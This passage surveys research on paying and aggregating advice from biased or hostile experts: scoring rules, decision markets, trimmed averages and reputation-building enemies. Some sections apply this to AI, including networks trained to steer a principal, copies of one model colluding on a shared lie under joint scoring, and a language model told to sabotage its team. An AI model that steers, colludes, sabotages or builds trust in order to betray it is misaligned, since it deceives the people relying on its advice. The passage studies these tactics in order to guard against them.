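Paying the expert a percentage of the profit works if the principal wants the highest expected profit. To find out which other preferences a payment rule can serve, Chen and colleagues let the expert recommend an action and forecast its outcome, and pay him for the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Let G(p) be what an honest expert expects to earn if the recommended action leads to the outcome probabilities p. He recommends the action with the highest G, so the rule works if G(p₁) is greater than G(p₀) whenever the principal strictly prefers p₁ to p₀.

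Not every ranking is possible, because G is always convex. That is, its value at a mixture of two distributions is at most the corresponding average of its values at the two. This is because the expert's expected pay for any fixed report is a linear function of the true probabilities. Honest reporting gives him the maximum of these linear functions, which is convex. Conversely, any convex function yields a suitable rule if it has a supporting plane at every distribution (a technical condition that matters only for distributions that rule out some outcome). So a principal with at least two actions can elicit her favourite without random choice exactly when some convex function with these supporting planes agrees with all her strict preferences.

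Expected payoff qualifies, since a linear function is convex. Expected payoff minus variance also qualifies, and suits a principal who dislikes risk. But a school with one prize for two equally good pupils might think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the prize to either pupil outright. No convex function is higher at the coin toss than at both certain outcomes, so no payment of this kind will reliably get the expert to recommend what the school wants.

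### Why the payment has to be a share

If the principal pays for the forecast with the quadratic rule, the expert again prefers the most predictable action. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives an example with m possible outcomes. The best action makes all of them equally likely, and an honest forecast of it has an expected score of 2/m − m(1/m)² = 1/m. Another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome, and an honest forecast of it scores 1. With four outcomes, the expert expects to be paid four times as much for recommending the bad action.

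Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the principal wants the highest expected payoff, she can strictly reward the expert for forecasting only one thing about the action he recommends, which is its expected payoff. Suppose two actions have the same expected payoff, but he earns more by recommending the more predictable one. If the other action became very slightly better, the principal would prefer it, yet he would still recommend the predictable one. His pay must therefore be the same for both, so she can't reward him for saying whether an expected payoff of 5 means 5 for certain or an even chance of 0 and 10. If she wants to know the risk of disaster, he has no incentive to work it out, though he has none to lie about it either.

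Apart from some edge cases, every rule that works has the form

payment = n(r)·y − c(r),

where r is the expected payoff he reports and y is the payoff that the principal then gets. He is in effect buying n(r) shares in her payoff for a total price of c(r). The number of shares can't be negative, because he would then want her to do badly. It also can't fall as r rises.

The principal can offer the expert shares at gradually increasing prices, using the same prices whichever action the expert recommends. The expert buys until the next share costs as much as he expects it to pay, so his purchases reveal the payoff he expects. Once he owns shares, he wants their payoff to be as high as possible. The principal can also give him shares at the start and let him sell some back.

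### A rule that pays p²

Othman and Sandholm's rule for actions that either succeed or fail is a simple example. The expert recommends an action and says that it will succeed with probability p. He receives 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − p², if it succeeds and loses p² if it fails. This is the same as paying p² for 2p shares that each pay 1 if the action succeeds. In total, n shares cost n²/4, so the price of the next share is n/2, which reaches p when he has bought 2p shares.

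If the true probability is q, he expects

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The expert therefore does strictly best by reporting honestly, which earns him q² in expectation. In the earlier example, if he steers the principal from an action that succeeds half the time to one that succeeds a quarter of the time, his expected pay falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. Under the quadratic rule, the same move raised his pay. The town without a payoff table also gets better advice. Its hydrologist expects to be paid 0.81 if he recommends the barrier, which saves the houses with probability 0.9, and nothing if he recommends demolition, however sure he is of the result.

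The rule costs the principal money even when the advice changes nothing. If the hydrologist thinks that doing nothing is best and will succeed with probability 0.7, he expects to be paid 0.49 for telling the town to do what it would have done anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that rules which strictly reward honesty pay something on average even for useless information. The expert must also be able to bear losses, or receive a salary large enough for the principal to deduct them. Suppose he gets 10% of any gain but never pays for a loss. He would then recommend a gamble with a 0.3 chance of 20 and a 0.7 chance of −10 over a certain 5, because his expected pay is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The principal's expected payoff would fall from 5 to −1.

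So far the expert has cared only about his average pay. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule that is proper for such an expert may not be proper for one who dislikes risk. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, a risk-averse expert still recommends the action most likely to succeed, but he buys fewer shares and so understates its chances. With more than two payoffs, he may recommend a different action. For example, if he values money at its square root, he would rather have 9 for certain than an even chance of 0 or 20. The known remedy, which requires the principal to know his utility function, is to apply the inverse of that function to the payments. Here that means paying him the square of each amount.

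A principal with private information can also pay the expert a share of her payoff. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the expert recommends an action for each observation the principal might make. For example, a hydrologist who thinks a flood is as likely as not would tell the town to evacuate if its river gauge reads high and to do nothing if it reads low. He doesn't need to see the gauge, and a share of the town's payoff gives him a reason to get both instructions right.

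She can even pay for advice she rejects if the relevant facts don't depend on what she does. Della Penna proposes scoring a recommendation by what it would have been worth given the facts that emerge. If the hydrologist recommends evacuation, but the town builds a barrier and the river floods, the town can look up the payoff for evacuating in a flood, which is 9, and pay him as if it had followed his advice. The town keeps the final say without weakening his incentive. This doesn't work for the energy company, which never learns how the other investment would have turned out.

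### An expert with something else to gain

A share competes with whatever else the expert wants. Suppose a worse action gives him a private gain of B and costs the principal D. If he holds a share s of her payoff, steering her to that action costs him sD, so the share deters him only if

sD ≥ B.

Suppose the hydrologist gains 0.3 whenever the town builds a barrier, because of his brother-in-law. If he believes the flood probability is 0.3, the barrier is worth 2.4 less to the town than doing nothing, so giving him 1/8 of the town's payoff is enough to deter him from recommending it. At a probability of 0.45, the barrier is only 0.6 worse, and his share must be 1/2. Between 0.475 and 0.5, even the town's entire payoff wouldn't deter him.

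Bad advice also does the least damage in these close cases. The hydrologist steers the town only if D is less than B/s, so with a share of 1/4 the town never loses more than 1.2 in a single decision. To use this bound, the town must know the most he could gain, but not which action he prefers. The town also has to pay him his share. With an honest and fully informed hydrologist the payoff is 9.7, and a quarter of that is about 2.4, nearly all of the 2.7 that his knowledge is worth. If the town charges him 1.75 in advance, a quarter of what it would get without him, the average cost falls to about 0.7.

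Buying complete honesty from a biased expert can cost more than it is worth. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, study a principal who can promise to pay for advice but keeps the decision. In the levee example, the hydrologist wants the levee b metres too high. If the town believes him, a small exaggeration reduces his loss by about 2b per metre, so his pay must fall by 2b for each extra metre he reports. The lowest such payments that are never negative are 2b(1 − θ), which average b. At a bias of 0.1, with money in the same units as the town's loss, the town pays 0.1 on average for perfect information but would lose only 0.083 by ignoring him.

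Krishna and Morgan prove that the best contract never elicits everything the expert knows and never pays for imprecise information. For example, the town could pay 0.05 − 0.2θ for an exact report of a height θ below 0.2, and nothing for a report that the height is "between 0.2 and 0.4" or "above 0.4". The hydrologist then has no reason to lie. The town pays 0.006 on average and loses another 0.0187 through imprecision, for a total of 0.0247. That is less than the 0.031 it loses when he reports without pay, but more than the 0.010 it loses by letting him choose the height without pay.

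The right payment also depends on the kind of outside interest the expert has. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, consider an adviser who shares in a project's gains and losses and whose only outside interest is his reputation. Everyone sees when a risky project he recommended fails, but nobody sees the good projects he never proposed, so he turns down some that his organisation would want. The cheapest way to make him less cautious is to pay him when a project he recommended fails.

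Suppose the expert's probability that a project will succeed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the organisation wants him to recommend every project above 0.5. If he needs an extra 1 on average to recommend a project at exactly 0.5, the organisation can pay him either 2 when a recommended project succeeds or 2 when it fails. The projects he recommends succeed 70% of the time, so the success bonus costs an average of 1.4 per recommendation, mostly for projects he would have recommended anyway. The failure payment costs only 0.6. Lukyanov and his co-authors find that the organisation should never correct the expert's caution completely, because the last few projects it would gain are worth very little.

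But an expert who secretly gains when a project fails would also collect the failure payment. If the principal sees only that her expert recommends too few good projects, she can't tell whether to compensate him for failures or penalize him more for them.

### Deducting a known gain

If the principal knows how much the expert gains from each decision, she can pay him an ordinary proper score minus his gain from the decision that his forecast leads to. Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule. The deduction cancels the gain, so the expert is left with only the score. Boutilier proves that every proper payment for such an expert has this form.

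In his example, a company asks the head of a division how likely demand for a new product is to be high. The division head gains influence if the company develops the product, and this is worth 0.1 to him in units of the quadratic score. Suppose the company develops it whenever he reports a probability of at least 0.5. If he believes the probability is 0.4, reporting 0.5 lowers his expected score by 0.02 but gains him 0.1 from development. If the company deducts 0.1 from his pay whenever it develops the product, the deduction cancels that gain, and reporting 0.5 leaves him 0.02 worse off than reporting 0.4.

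The method works only when the expert forecasts a state that the principal can observe whatever she decides. Demand for a product may not qualify, since a company that abandons the product might never learn how well it would have sold. If the result depends on the action, the principal can pay the expert a share of the result and deduct his known gain from the action. Any positive share is then enough to make him recommend the best action.

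The division head might refuse to take part if the deductions are large. The company could instead pay him 0.1 whenever it abandons the product and nothing when it goes ahead. He then does equally well whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to be honest or careful. Boutilier shows that this is the cheapest kind of rule that leaves the expert at least as well off as he would be under any decision the principal might have made without him. An employer who can order a forecast doesn't need to pay this much.

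A principal who knows the expert's gains only roughly can still limit how far he misreports. If she knows each gain to within δ, he can profit by at most 2δ from misreporting, because she may overestimate his gain from one decision and underestimate his gain from another. The limit falls to δ if she always uses the same point in each range of possible gains, such as the midpoint. Under the quadratic rule, a possible profit of 0.02 can move his report by at most 0.1, because a larger lie would lower his expected score by more than 0.02.

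A lie matters only if it changes the decision, which can happen only when the expert's belief is close to a threshold. In the town's worst case, the hydrologist believes 0.4 and reports 0.5, and the town loses 1.2. Multiplying the score by 100 would reduce his largest lie to 0.01 and the town's largest loss to 0.12, but the town would have to risk much larger payments. Boutilier suggests making the penalty for lying steep only near the thresholds, and steepest where the wrong decision would do the most harm. The principal can also keep her thresholds secret, which reduces the expert's incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

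Boutilier expects compensation to be worthwhile when the expert's interests are close to the principal's or his stake is small compared with hers, but most adversaries meet neither condition.

### Paying an adversary

Suppose an adversarial hydrologist values each unit of damage to the town at k units of money. His gain from a decision is then −k times the town's payoff. Boutilier's compensation deducts this gain, so it includes a payment to him of k times the town's payoff.

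If he holds a share s, he cares about (s − k) times the town's payoff. He therefore wants what the town wants when s is above k, but when s is below k he still wants the worst available action, only less strongly. A share that is slightly too small leads a biased expert to give bad advice in close cases, but it leads an adversary to give the worst possible advice every time. For example, a share of 0.25 makes a hydrologist with k = 0.24 completely reliable and has no effect on the recommendations of one with k = 0.26.

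The town therefore needs a dependable upper limit on k. Even with one, hiring him may not be worthwhile. His honest advice raises the town's payoff by 2.7, which he counts as a loss of 2.7k, so he won't give it for less than 2.7k. If k is 1 or more, the town would have to pay him at least as much as the advice is worth. If he doesn't care about money, no share is large enough to make him advise honestly.

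Limits on what he can gain or lose make matters worse. Suppose k is 0.2 and the hydrologist's share is 0.25, but his choice of action can change his pay by at most 3. Evacuating needlessly in a dry season costs the town 10. He values this damage at 2 but would lose 2.5 in pay, so he doesn't recommend it. Demolishing the town costs it 30, which is worth 6 to him. Without the limit he would lose 7.5 in pay, but with it he loses only 3, so he recommends demolition. In general, if his pay can change by at most M, it can't deter him from damage greater than M/k. Payment can therefore prevent small harms but not the largest ones, so the town itself still has to rule out demolition.

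## Several experts, some of them adversarial

So far the town has relied on one expert and had nobody else to ask whether his advice was sound. A second expert may contradict the first, but whether that helps depends on how the town pays the experts, how it combines their reports, and how many of them are hostile.

### Decision markets

The energy company that paid experts for improving on each other's forecasts was running a decision market, with the experts as traders and the current forecasts for solar and wind as prices. When trading ended, the company built whichever option had the higher price and canceled every trade on the other.

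An expert in the earlier example gained by understating wind's chance of profit. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a trader can also gain by exaggerating the worse action's chance. Suppose the market prices are 0.7 for solar, which is correct, and 0.2 for wind, but a trader knows that wind's real chance is 0.6. If he corrects wind's price to 0.6, the company builds solar, cancels his trade and pays him nothing. If he raises it to 0.71, the company builds wind and has a 0.6 chance of profit instead of 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, he then expects to earn 2 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.11², or about 0.30, for improving on the old price.

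Other traders have little reason to undo this. If one of them lowered wind's price to 0.6, the company would build solar and cancel his trade too. He does best by lowering it to just above 0.7, which earns him about 0.004, and the company still builds wind.

An adversary can get the company to choose the worse project at no cost to himself. Suppose both prices are right, at 0.7 for solar and 0.6 for wind. He could get wind built by raising its price to 0.71, but that would cost him 0.024 on average. Lowering solar to 0.59 has the same effect and costs him nothing, because the company then builds wind and cancels all the solar trades. Anyone who trades after him can profit by raising solar again, so he should trade just before the market closes. The company can make this harder by closing the market at a random time.

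There is good evidence that traders don't always push a manipulated price all the way back. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, experimented on 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose traders could give their winnings to charity. In each market they randomly chose to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or do nothing. They then recorded prices hourly for 30 days and again after 60 days. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results.

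Rasooly and Rozzi say the effect lasts partly because traders treat the price as evidence of what others know, so a false price changes their beliefs. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders and more activity, or if another site gave a probability for the same event. A decision market for a town's flood defences would probably have few traders and no such outside source.

The bets were real, but nobody used these prices to choose an action. In a decision market, a change of five points changes the decision only if two actions are almost level, and choosing the slightly worse one then does little damage, so an adversary would want to move prices much further. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that larger shocks would be less persuasive because the resulting prices would look implausible.

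### Why experts must not profit from failure

The energy company could instead sell traders shares in its own profit, as it could with a single expert. In most markets, pessimists can also sell short, meaning they sell shares they don't own and gain if the shares turn out to be worth little. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a principal who wants honest advice has to forbid short selling.

Suppose a trader has sold short ten shares that each pay 1 if the company's project succeeds. He then learns that solar has a 0.7 chance of success and wind only 0.6. If he persuades the company to build wind, he expects to pay out 6 instead of 7. He now gains from giving bad advice, even though he had no grudge against the company when he made the trade.

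The proof extends the result for one expert. If an expert's private evidence could overturn any conclusion the others have reached, then once the others' reports are fixed, he is in the same position as a single expert. So he can never hold a negative number of shares, though a pessimist can still sell back shares that the principal gave him at the start.

This also means the principal can't pay experts according to how much they change her mind. She must pay the same for two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected payoff, even if one changes her plan and the other confirms it. An ordinary prediction market, by contrast, pays nothing on average to someone who agrees with the price. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest offering more shares to experts whose kind of information seems more useful beforehand.

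### Scoring forecasters against each other

Shares make experts care about the principal's payoff. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, takes a different approach and makes forecasters indifferent to which action she takes. The principal asks at least two forecasters what each action would lead to, takes one action, and pays each forecaster

his own score − the average score of the others,

where the score is any strictly proper one for the action taken. These payments always add up to zero.

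Hudson gives the example of a hospital deciding which patients should get extra care. One type of patient dies with probability 0.9 without the care and 0.2 with it. The hospital pays a single forecaster by the quadratic rule. An honest forecast leads the hospital to give the care, and the forecaster's expected payment is 0.68. If he says that patients who get the care would die with probability 0.95, the hospital withholds it, and his expected payment rises to 0.82 because outcomes without the care are easier to predict.

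Suppose two forecasters both know the true risks. For each action, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast, and it then takes the action that looks best. If both forecasters are honest, they get the same score, so each is paid zero. They would also be paid zero if the hospital withheld care, so neither gains from making it choose the more predictable action.

If both experts falsely say that the risk with care is 0.95, the hospital withholds the care and they are again paid zero. But either could then do better by forecasting 0.2, because the hospital would use his forecast and give the care, and he would win 2 × 0.75², or about 1.1, from his rival.

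The two forecasters might instead make the wrong action look good by saying that the risk without care is only 0.1. The hospital would then withhold care, but again either forecaster could gain by being honest. If he changed his forecast to 0.9, the hospital would still follow his rival's 0.1, and he would win 2 × 0.8², or about 1.3. So in every equilibrium, the hospital gives the care and both forecasters are honest about its effect.

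The hospital has to use the more favourable forecast. Otherwise, a forecaster could say the care was deadly, and the hospital would never find out he was wrong. With two forecasters and a principal who maximises her expected payoff, averaging their forecasts also works. With three or more, they might all understate how good the best action is so badly that no single honest forecast could bring the average back up. The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging still works if forecasters can change their reports as a group, or if the principal occasionally leaves out one forecaster at random.

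Forecasters have no reason to lie about actions the principal doesn't take, but they also have little reason to be accurate about them. If she wants good forecasts for those actions too, she can randomise her choice. With a single expert, she had to give every action some chance, including demolition. With several, under mild conditions, she can randomise only among actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. She can handle a long list of actions by repeatedly asking which half contains the best option, which takes only ten comparisons for about a thousand actions.

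Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Training rewarded the networks both for accuracy and for steering a simulated principal. Networks trained alone became very accurate about the actions the principal took but less accurate about actions in general, and her payoff stopped improving. When Hudson scored each network against a copy of itself, accuracy and her payoff both kept rising. In a second experiment, the same scoring also reduced steering that networks had already learned. These experiments are a useful check on the theory, but they used randomly generated outcomes and preferences, not a real decision.

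### When a rival forecaster isn't a check

The proof depends on the hospital's two forecasters having the same information. Suppose the energy company uses two forecasters who agree that solar has a 0.7 chance of success. One knows that wind's chance is 0.6, and the other wrongly believes it is 0.2. The better-informed forecaster can make the company build wind by forecasting 0.71 for it. He then wins about 0.30 from his rival. This is the same amount the trader gained in the decision market, with the rival's mistaken forecast in place of the old price.

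Hudson acknowledges the assumption and considers it less worrying if both forecasts come from the same AI model. In one version of the experiments, randomly switching off parts of the network made the two forecasts differ, and this caused no dishonesty. But the differences were small and didn't consistently favour either forecaster.

However, using two copies of one model makes collusion easier. Two forecasters can't take money from the principal by colluding, because their payments add up to zero. For the same reason, they lose nothing by telling the same lie. If both want the hospital's patients to die, they can both say that care is dangerous, and each is still paid zero. The method therefore needs at least one forecaster who would rather win the contest than do harm, and copies of a hostile system may not include one.

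A single adversary can defeat this rule if he is willing to accept a lower score. Since the hospital uses the more favourable forecast, he can say that only 19% of patients would die without care, and the hospital withholds it. His score falls by about 1.0, and 70 more patients in every hundred die. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help, because he can forecast no deaths without care and certain death with it. The average forecast is then 45% deaths without care and 60% with it, so the hospital again withholds care.

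A biased forecaster compares this loss with his outside gain. To get the principal to take an action whose chance of success is D lower than the alternative's, he has to overstate that chance by at least D, so he loses at least 2D² under the quadratic rule. That is 0.98 if D is 0.7, but only 0.005 if D is 0.05. If he were instead paid a share s of the principal's payoff, he would lose sD, which shrinks more slowly as D falls.

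In a simpler arrangement, also with two experts, the principal asks one to recommend an action and pays him a share of the result. She asks the other to forecast the result of that action and pays him according to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The forecaster can't change the recommendation, so he has no reason to misreport his forecast. The two experts don't need the same information, but the recommender must still be someone whom a share of the result can motivate.

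Joint scoring works for preferences that no payment to a single expert can serve, such as those of the school that wanted to toss a coin for its prize. The principal also doesn't have to put a value on the result when she pays. But she has to compare entire forecasts before choosing, which may be harder than judging one actual result afterwards. In a complicated decision, the forecasts might cover thousands of possible outcomes, and forecasters could then look for actions whose forecasts impress her.

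### Discarding the extremes

A principal who can't motivate every expert can limit how much any one of them influences her. For example, if a few figure-skating judges may have taken bribes, the organisers can drop the highest and lowest marks and average the rest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, find conditions under which this is the best possible rule.

In their model, each of n experts reports "high" or "low", for example to say whether his evidence points to a flood. Honest experts are all equally accurate, but their mistakes may be related in ways the principal doesn't know. Up to k experts are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone else's report and coordinate their lies. The principal turns the reports into a probability and wants to minimise her regret, which is how much larger her error is than it would be if she knew how the experts'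 mistakes were related and which experts were honest.

If the error is the plain difference between the stated probability and the truth, the best rule counts "high" as 1 and "low" as 0, drops the k highest and k lowest reports, and averages the rest. When x experts say "high", the result is

(x − k)/(n − 2k),

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. Suppose one of ten hydrologists is hostile and seven predict a flood. The town drops one report from each side and gets 6/8, or 0.75.

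The rule is best only if the adversaries' share γ is small enough. The general condition involves the prior and the experts' accuracy in each state. If both states are equally likely and honest experts are right with probability q in each, it becomes

(1 − γ)q ≥ 1/2.

Honest experts who are right must make up at least half of the group on average. If honest experts are right 80% of the time, up to 37.5% of the group can be adversaries. If they are right 60% of the time, the limit is about 17%. Above the limit, the principal should ignore all the experts.

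The worst-case regret for experts who are right 80% of the time is as follows. Always answering one half would give 0.5.

| Share of adversaries | Plain average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.225 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Adding experts doesn't help if the share of adversaries stays the same, because in the worst case the honest ones make their mistakes together. The principal must also choose how many reports to drop. If one expert in ten is adversarial and she drops two reports from each side instead of one, her regret rises from 0.225 to about 0.26, which is still lower than if she dropped none.

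Squared error leads to a more cautious rule. With one adversary in ten, equally likely states and 80% accuracy, the pooled probability stays between 0.225 and 0.775, and seven reports of "high" give about 0.64. As with the trust region for a single doubtful expert, the town moderates extreme conclusions. But it now has to know the prior and how accurate honest experts are. If it knows only the prior, the best rule is to stick to the prior whatever the experts report.

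Guo and Kong also tested their squared-error rule on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 pictures to detect whether a picture belonged to a certain class, such as cats. They added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. The rule had lower squared error than averaging or majority voting, though voting came close because the honest classifiers were usually right. Averaging did better when the adversaries were few and answered at random. The tests covered only picture labelling, and no action depended on the answers.

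### Pooling probabilities or voting on actions

The guarantees for trimming depend on experts having only two possible answers. Guo and Kong find that with a wider range of reports and information, even a small group of adversaries can do serious damage. This is because a good pooling method responds to rare but strong evidence, which an adversary can fabricate.

Suppose three honest hydrologists each have independent evidence that alone would raise the probability of a flood from 0.3 to 0.45. In a vote, all three would recommend doing nothing. But by Bayes' rule their combined evidence raises the probability to about 0.75, and the town should evacuate. If a fourth, hostile hydrologist reports 0.01 and the town treats his report in the same way, the probability falls to 0.07. A vote would limit him to one vote in four, but the three honest hydrologists would make the wrong decision even without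 him.

Averaging probabilities limits each expert's influence but doesn't remove it. If four honest hydrologists report 0.45 and a hostile one reports 1, the average is 0.56 and the town builds a barrier it doesn't need. Dropping the highest and lowest reports brings the average back to 0.45, and a vote also gives the right result. Neither method helps much if the honest experts are evenly split. If two report 0.1 and two report 0.9, a fifth expert can decide whether the town does nothing or evacuates with either method.

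Votes reveal more about the strength of evidence if experts sometimes make mistakes. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) studies honest experts who usually choose the better action but are more likely to choose the worse one when the two are close. If many of them vote for the worse option, the decision was probably close. Perfectly consistent experts would all vote the same way, so their votes wouldn't show how close it was. Huang and colleagues prove that majority voting is the most robust rule if experts are inconsistent enough. They also found that groups of three or more answers from a language model were more accurate when its output was moderately random. An adversary could exploit such a rule, since his deliberate errors would look like ordinary ones.

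Experts can also discuss a question before they vote. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of language models rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In one experiment, they gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. Performance fell very little, whatever the size of the team.

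But the teams also made poor use of real experts. When one member had the official answers and the others knew this, the team's error was still 82% larger than that member's in the moon task and 59% larger in the sea task. In the transcripts, members proposed compromises when they should have deferred to the expert. Pappu and colleagues suggest that this habit diluted the saboteur's influence. These tasks used two small models from 2024, fictional emergencies and a single saboteur. A more capable adversary might make its ranking look like a reasonable compromise.

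The same trade-off applies to trimming. If only one of ten hydrologists has seen a crack in the embankment, his report looks just like a hostile one, and the town discards it. Trimming works best when honest experts have similar information, because a report far from the others is then more likely to be dishonest than honest.

### Letting a group decide

A principal can also leave the decision to the experts as a group. In a laboratory experiment with 324 participants, Fehrler and Janas (2021, *Delegation to a Group*) compared this with asking each expert separately. Two experts could pay to learn whether a jar was red or blue. Competent experts who paid always learned the color, while incompetent ones who paid learned it one time in ten. The experts earned more if an observer thought them competent, and the principal earned more if the decision was right.

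An expert who admits to the principal that he doesn't know looks incompetent, so he may guess instead, and his guess can contradict good advice. In a private discussion he can safely defer to a better-informed colleague. As expected, uninformed experts admitted ignorance more often to other experts (78% of messages) than to the principal (36%).

Delegating the decision to the experts as a group should work worse when information is expensive, because each expert can rely on the other to pay for it. In theory, competent experts at the highest price would always buy information if the principal asked them separately and never if they decided as a group. The actual rates were 70% and 60%. Groups therefore made more correct decisions at that price, as they also did when information was free. At the middle price there was no significant difference.

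Most principals nevertheless preferred to ask the experts separately, and only 25% to 37% delegated, depending on the price of information. Reluctance to give up control explains only part of this preference. In another version, the group only advised and the principal made the final decision, but 54% of principals still chose to ask the experts separately.

Participants in this experiment earned real money, though only €1.25 for a correct decision, and none of the experts wanted the principal to fail. Private discussion would be riskier with a saboteur in the group. He could claim to know the colour of the jar, and an uninformed colleague would probably believe him. The principal would see only the joint decision, so she couldn't discard his report or find out later who had misled the group. This gives her a reason to consult experts separately that didn't apply in the experiment.

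Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more open design for a mixed crowd of trustworthy and hostile agents, in which agents propose actions and others may challenge them. Nobody has tested it. One honest agent could challenge a harmful proposal even if most of the crowd were hostile. But a hostile agent could also challenge good proposals, and if every challenge blocked an action, he could keep the principal at her default indefinitely. To discourage this, she would have to penalise unfounded challenges, but she can't easily tell which were unfounded if she never takes the actions they blocked.

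## Repeated decisions and experts who build trust first

A town that consults the same hydrologist every year can judge him by his past forecasts. A hostile hydrologist knows this, so he may forecast accurately for years to make the town believe a false forecast later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a decision maker who doesn't know whether her adviser is a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She can only learn which he is from what he does. An enemy therefore has a reason to give her good advice at first and "cash in on his reputation" later.

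### When an enemy waits

Suppose the town will consult the hydrologist for two seasons, and the second matters twice as much because the town is growing. He always knows whether the flood will come. He is honest with probability 0.8, which is enough for the town to believe him. If he reports falsely in the first season, the town knows he is an enemy and does nothing in the second.

| Hydrologist | First season | Second season | Total |
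|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9.7 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ignored in both seasons | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Enemy who lies at once | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Enemy who waits | 9.7 | 0 | 9.7 |

The enemy does more harm by waiting. More generally, suppose the second season matters k times as much as the first. If he lies before a dry first season, the town loses 10 immediately, but it then ignores him and gets 7k in the second season. If he waits, the town gets nothing in the second season. He therefore waits if 7k is more than 10, so the stakes have to rise by at least 43%. If he lies before a flood, the town loses only 9, so a rise of 29% is enough.

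He will wait longer for a more important season. By the same reasoning, he would forecast accurately for ten ordinary seasons if the eleventh mattered about five times as much.

Those ten seasons shouldn't increase the town's trust in him. If an enemy would also have told the truth in them, his accurate forecasts are no evidence that he is a friend, and the probability that he is honest stays at 0.8. A correct forecast is evidence only if an enemy might have lied. It can raise the town's trust from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, only if the town expects an enemy to lie at least 36% of the time. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the enemy in Sobel's model as sometimes telling the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lying to exploit it.

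The town can make an enemy reveal himself early if it controls the stakes. If they start small and rise by less than 29% a season, he never gains by waiting, so he lies in the first season, when he can do the least damage. At 25% a season, the town needs about ten seasons to raise the stakes ninefold. But the town makes little use of an honest hydrologist while the stakes are rising, and such a schedule may not be possible with a river.

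Raising the stakes has a different purpose if the other party is biased but not an enemy. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study the reverse case, where the adviser's aims are known but the decision maker may have a hidden bias. The stakes again start small, but they grow fast enough to give a biased decision maker a reason to behave well now. They grow faster when her possible bias is larger. This works because the adviser gains from communicating even with a biased decision maker, whereas an enemy would only delay the betrayal until it did more harm.

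### Honest mistakes and honest lies

An enemy can lie more than once if honest experts also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information and found that a dishonest adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

Suppose an honest hydrologist is right 90% of the time. An enemy with the same information who lies one season in ten is right 82% of the time. If the town's trust starts at 0.8, a wrong forecast lowers it only to 0.69, and a right one raises it to 0.81. On average, the town's trust in such an enemy would take over 90 seasons to fall to 0.2. The enemy can also save his lies for the seasons that matter most.

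Keeping a record can also make unbiased experts less useful. In Morris's model, a bad adviser always wants a higher action, so any report that favours a high action makes an adviser seem more likely to be bad, even if the report turns out to be right. A good adviser may then lie so that the decision maker will listen to him in future. For example, an unbiased hydrologist might understate the flood risk to avoid seeming to favour the construction industry. If he cares enough about later decisions, his advice on the current one conveys no information.

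Morris finds that when a decision maker learns from an adviser's record, a bad adviser behaves better and the decision maker finds out more about whom she is dealing with. But she also loses some honest advice, and this loss can outweigh both gains.

### Weighting experts by their records

These models require the town to work out what an enemy would do. In online learning, a branch of computer science, *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) instead assumes nothing about how events arise. It compares the decision maker's total loss with that of the best expert in hindsight, and the difference is called her regret.

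Suppose N hydrologists each give a probability of a flood every season. The town can combine them as follows.

1. It gives each hydrologist the same weight, 1/N.
2. It uses the weighted average of their probabilities as its own forecast.
3. After the season, it multiplies each weight by the probability that hydrologist gave to what happened, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 every season.

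When two hydrologists give flood probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the town's first forecast is the average, 0.55. If the river floods, their weights become 0.82 and 0.18. If they then say 0.1 and 0.6, the town's next forecast is 0.19.

The guarantee uses logarithmic loss, which is −ln p when p is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Over any number of seasons, the product of the town's probabilities for what happened is exactly the average of the hydrologists' products. This average is at least 1/N times the best hydrologist's product. Taking logarithms gives

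town's total loss ≤ best expert's total loss + ln N.

With ten hydrologists, the excess is at most 2.3 no matter how many seasons the town consults them, even if nine of them are adversaries who coordinate their lies. But in a single decision, the town couldn't tell the one honest expert from the nine hostile ones.

The guarantee also covers an adversary who builds up trust first. To gain most of the weight, he must forecast much better than the others, and his good forecasts offset the later bad one. But logarithmic loss counts every season equally, even if the town has far more at stake in some.

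Suppose a town has two hydrologists, an honest one who knows only that the river floods in 30% of seasons and an adversary who knows in advance whether each season will bring a flood. For ten seasons, three of them with floods, the adversary gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct outcome. The town takes the right action every time and gains 27 more than it would have by following the honest hydrologist. The adversary now has 99.4% of the weight. Before a dry eleventh season, he puts the probability of a flood at 0.99, and the town evacuates.

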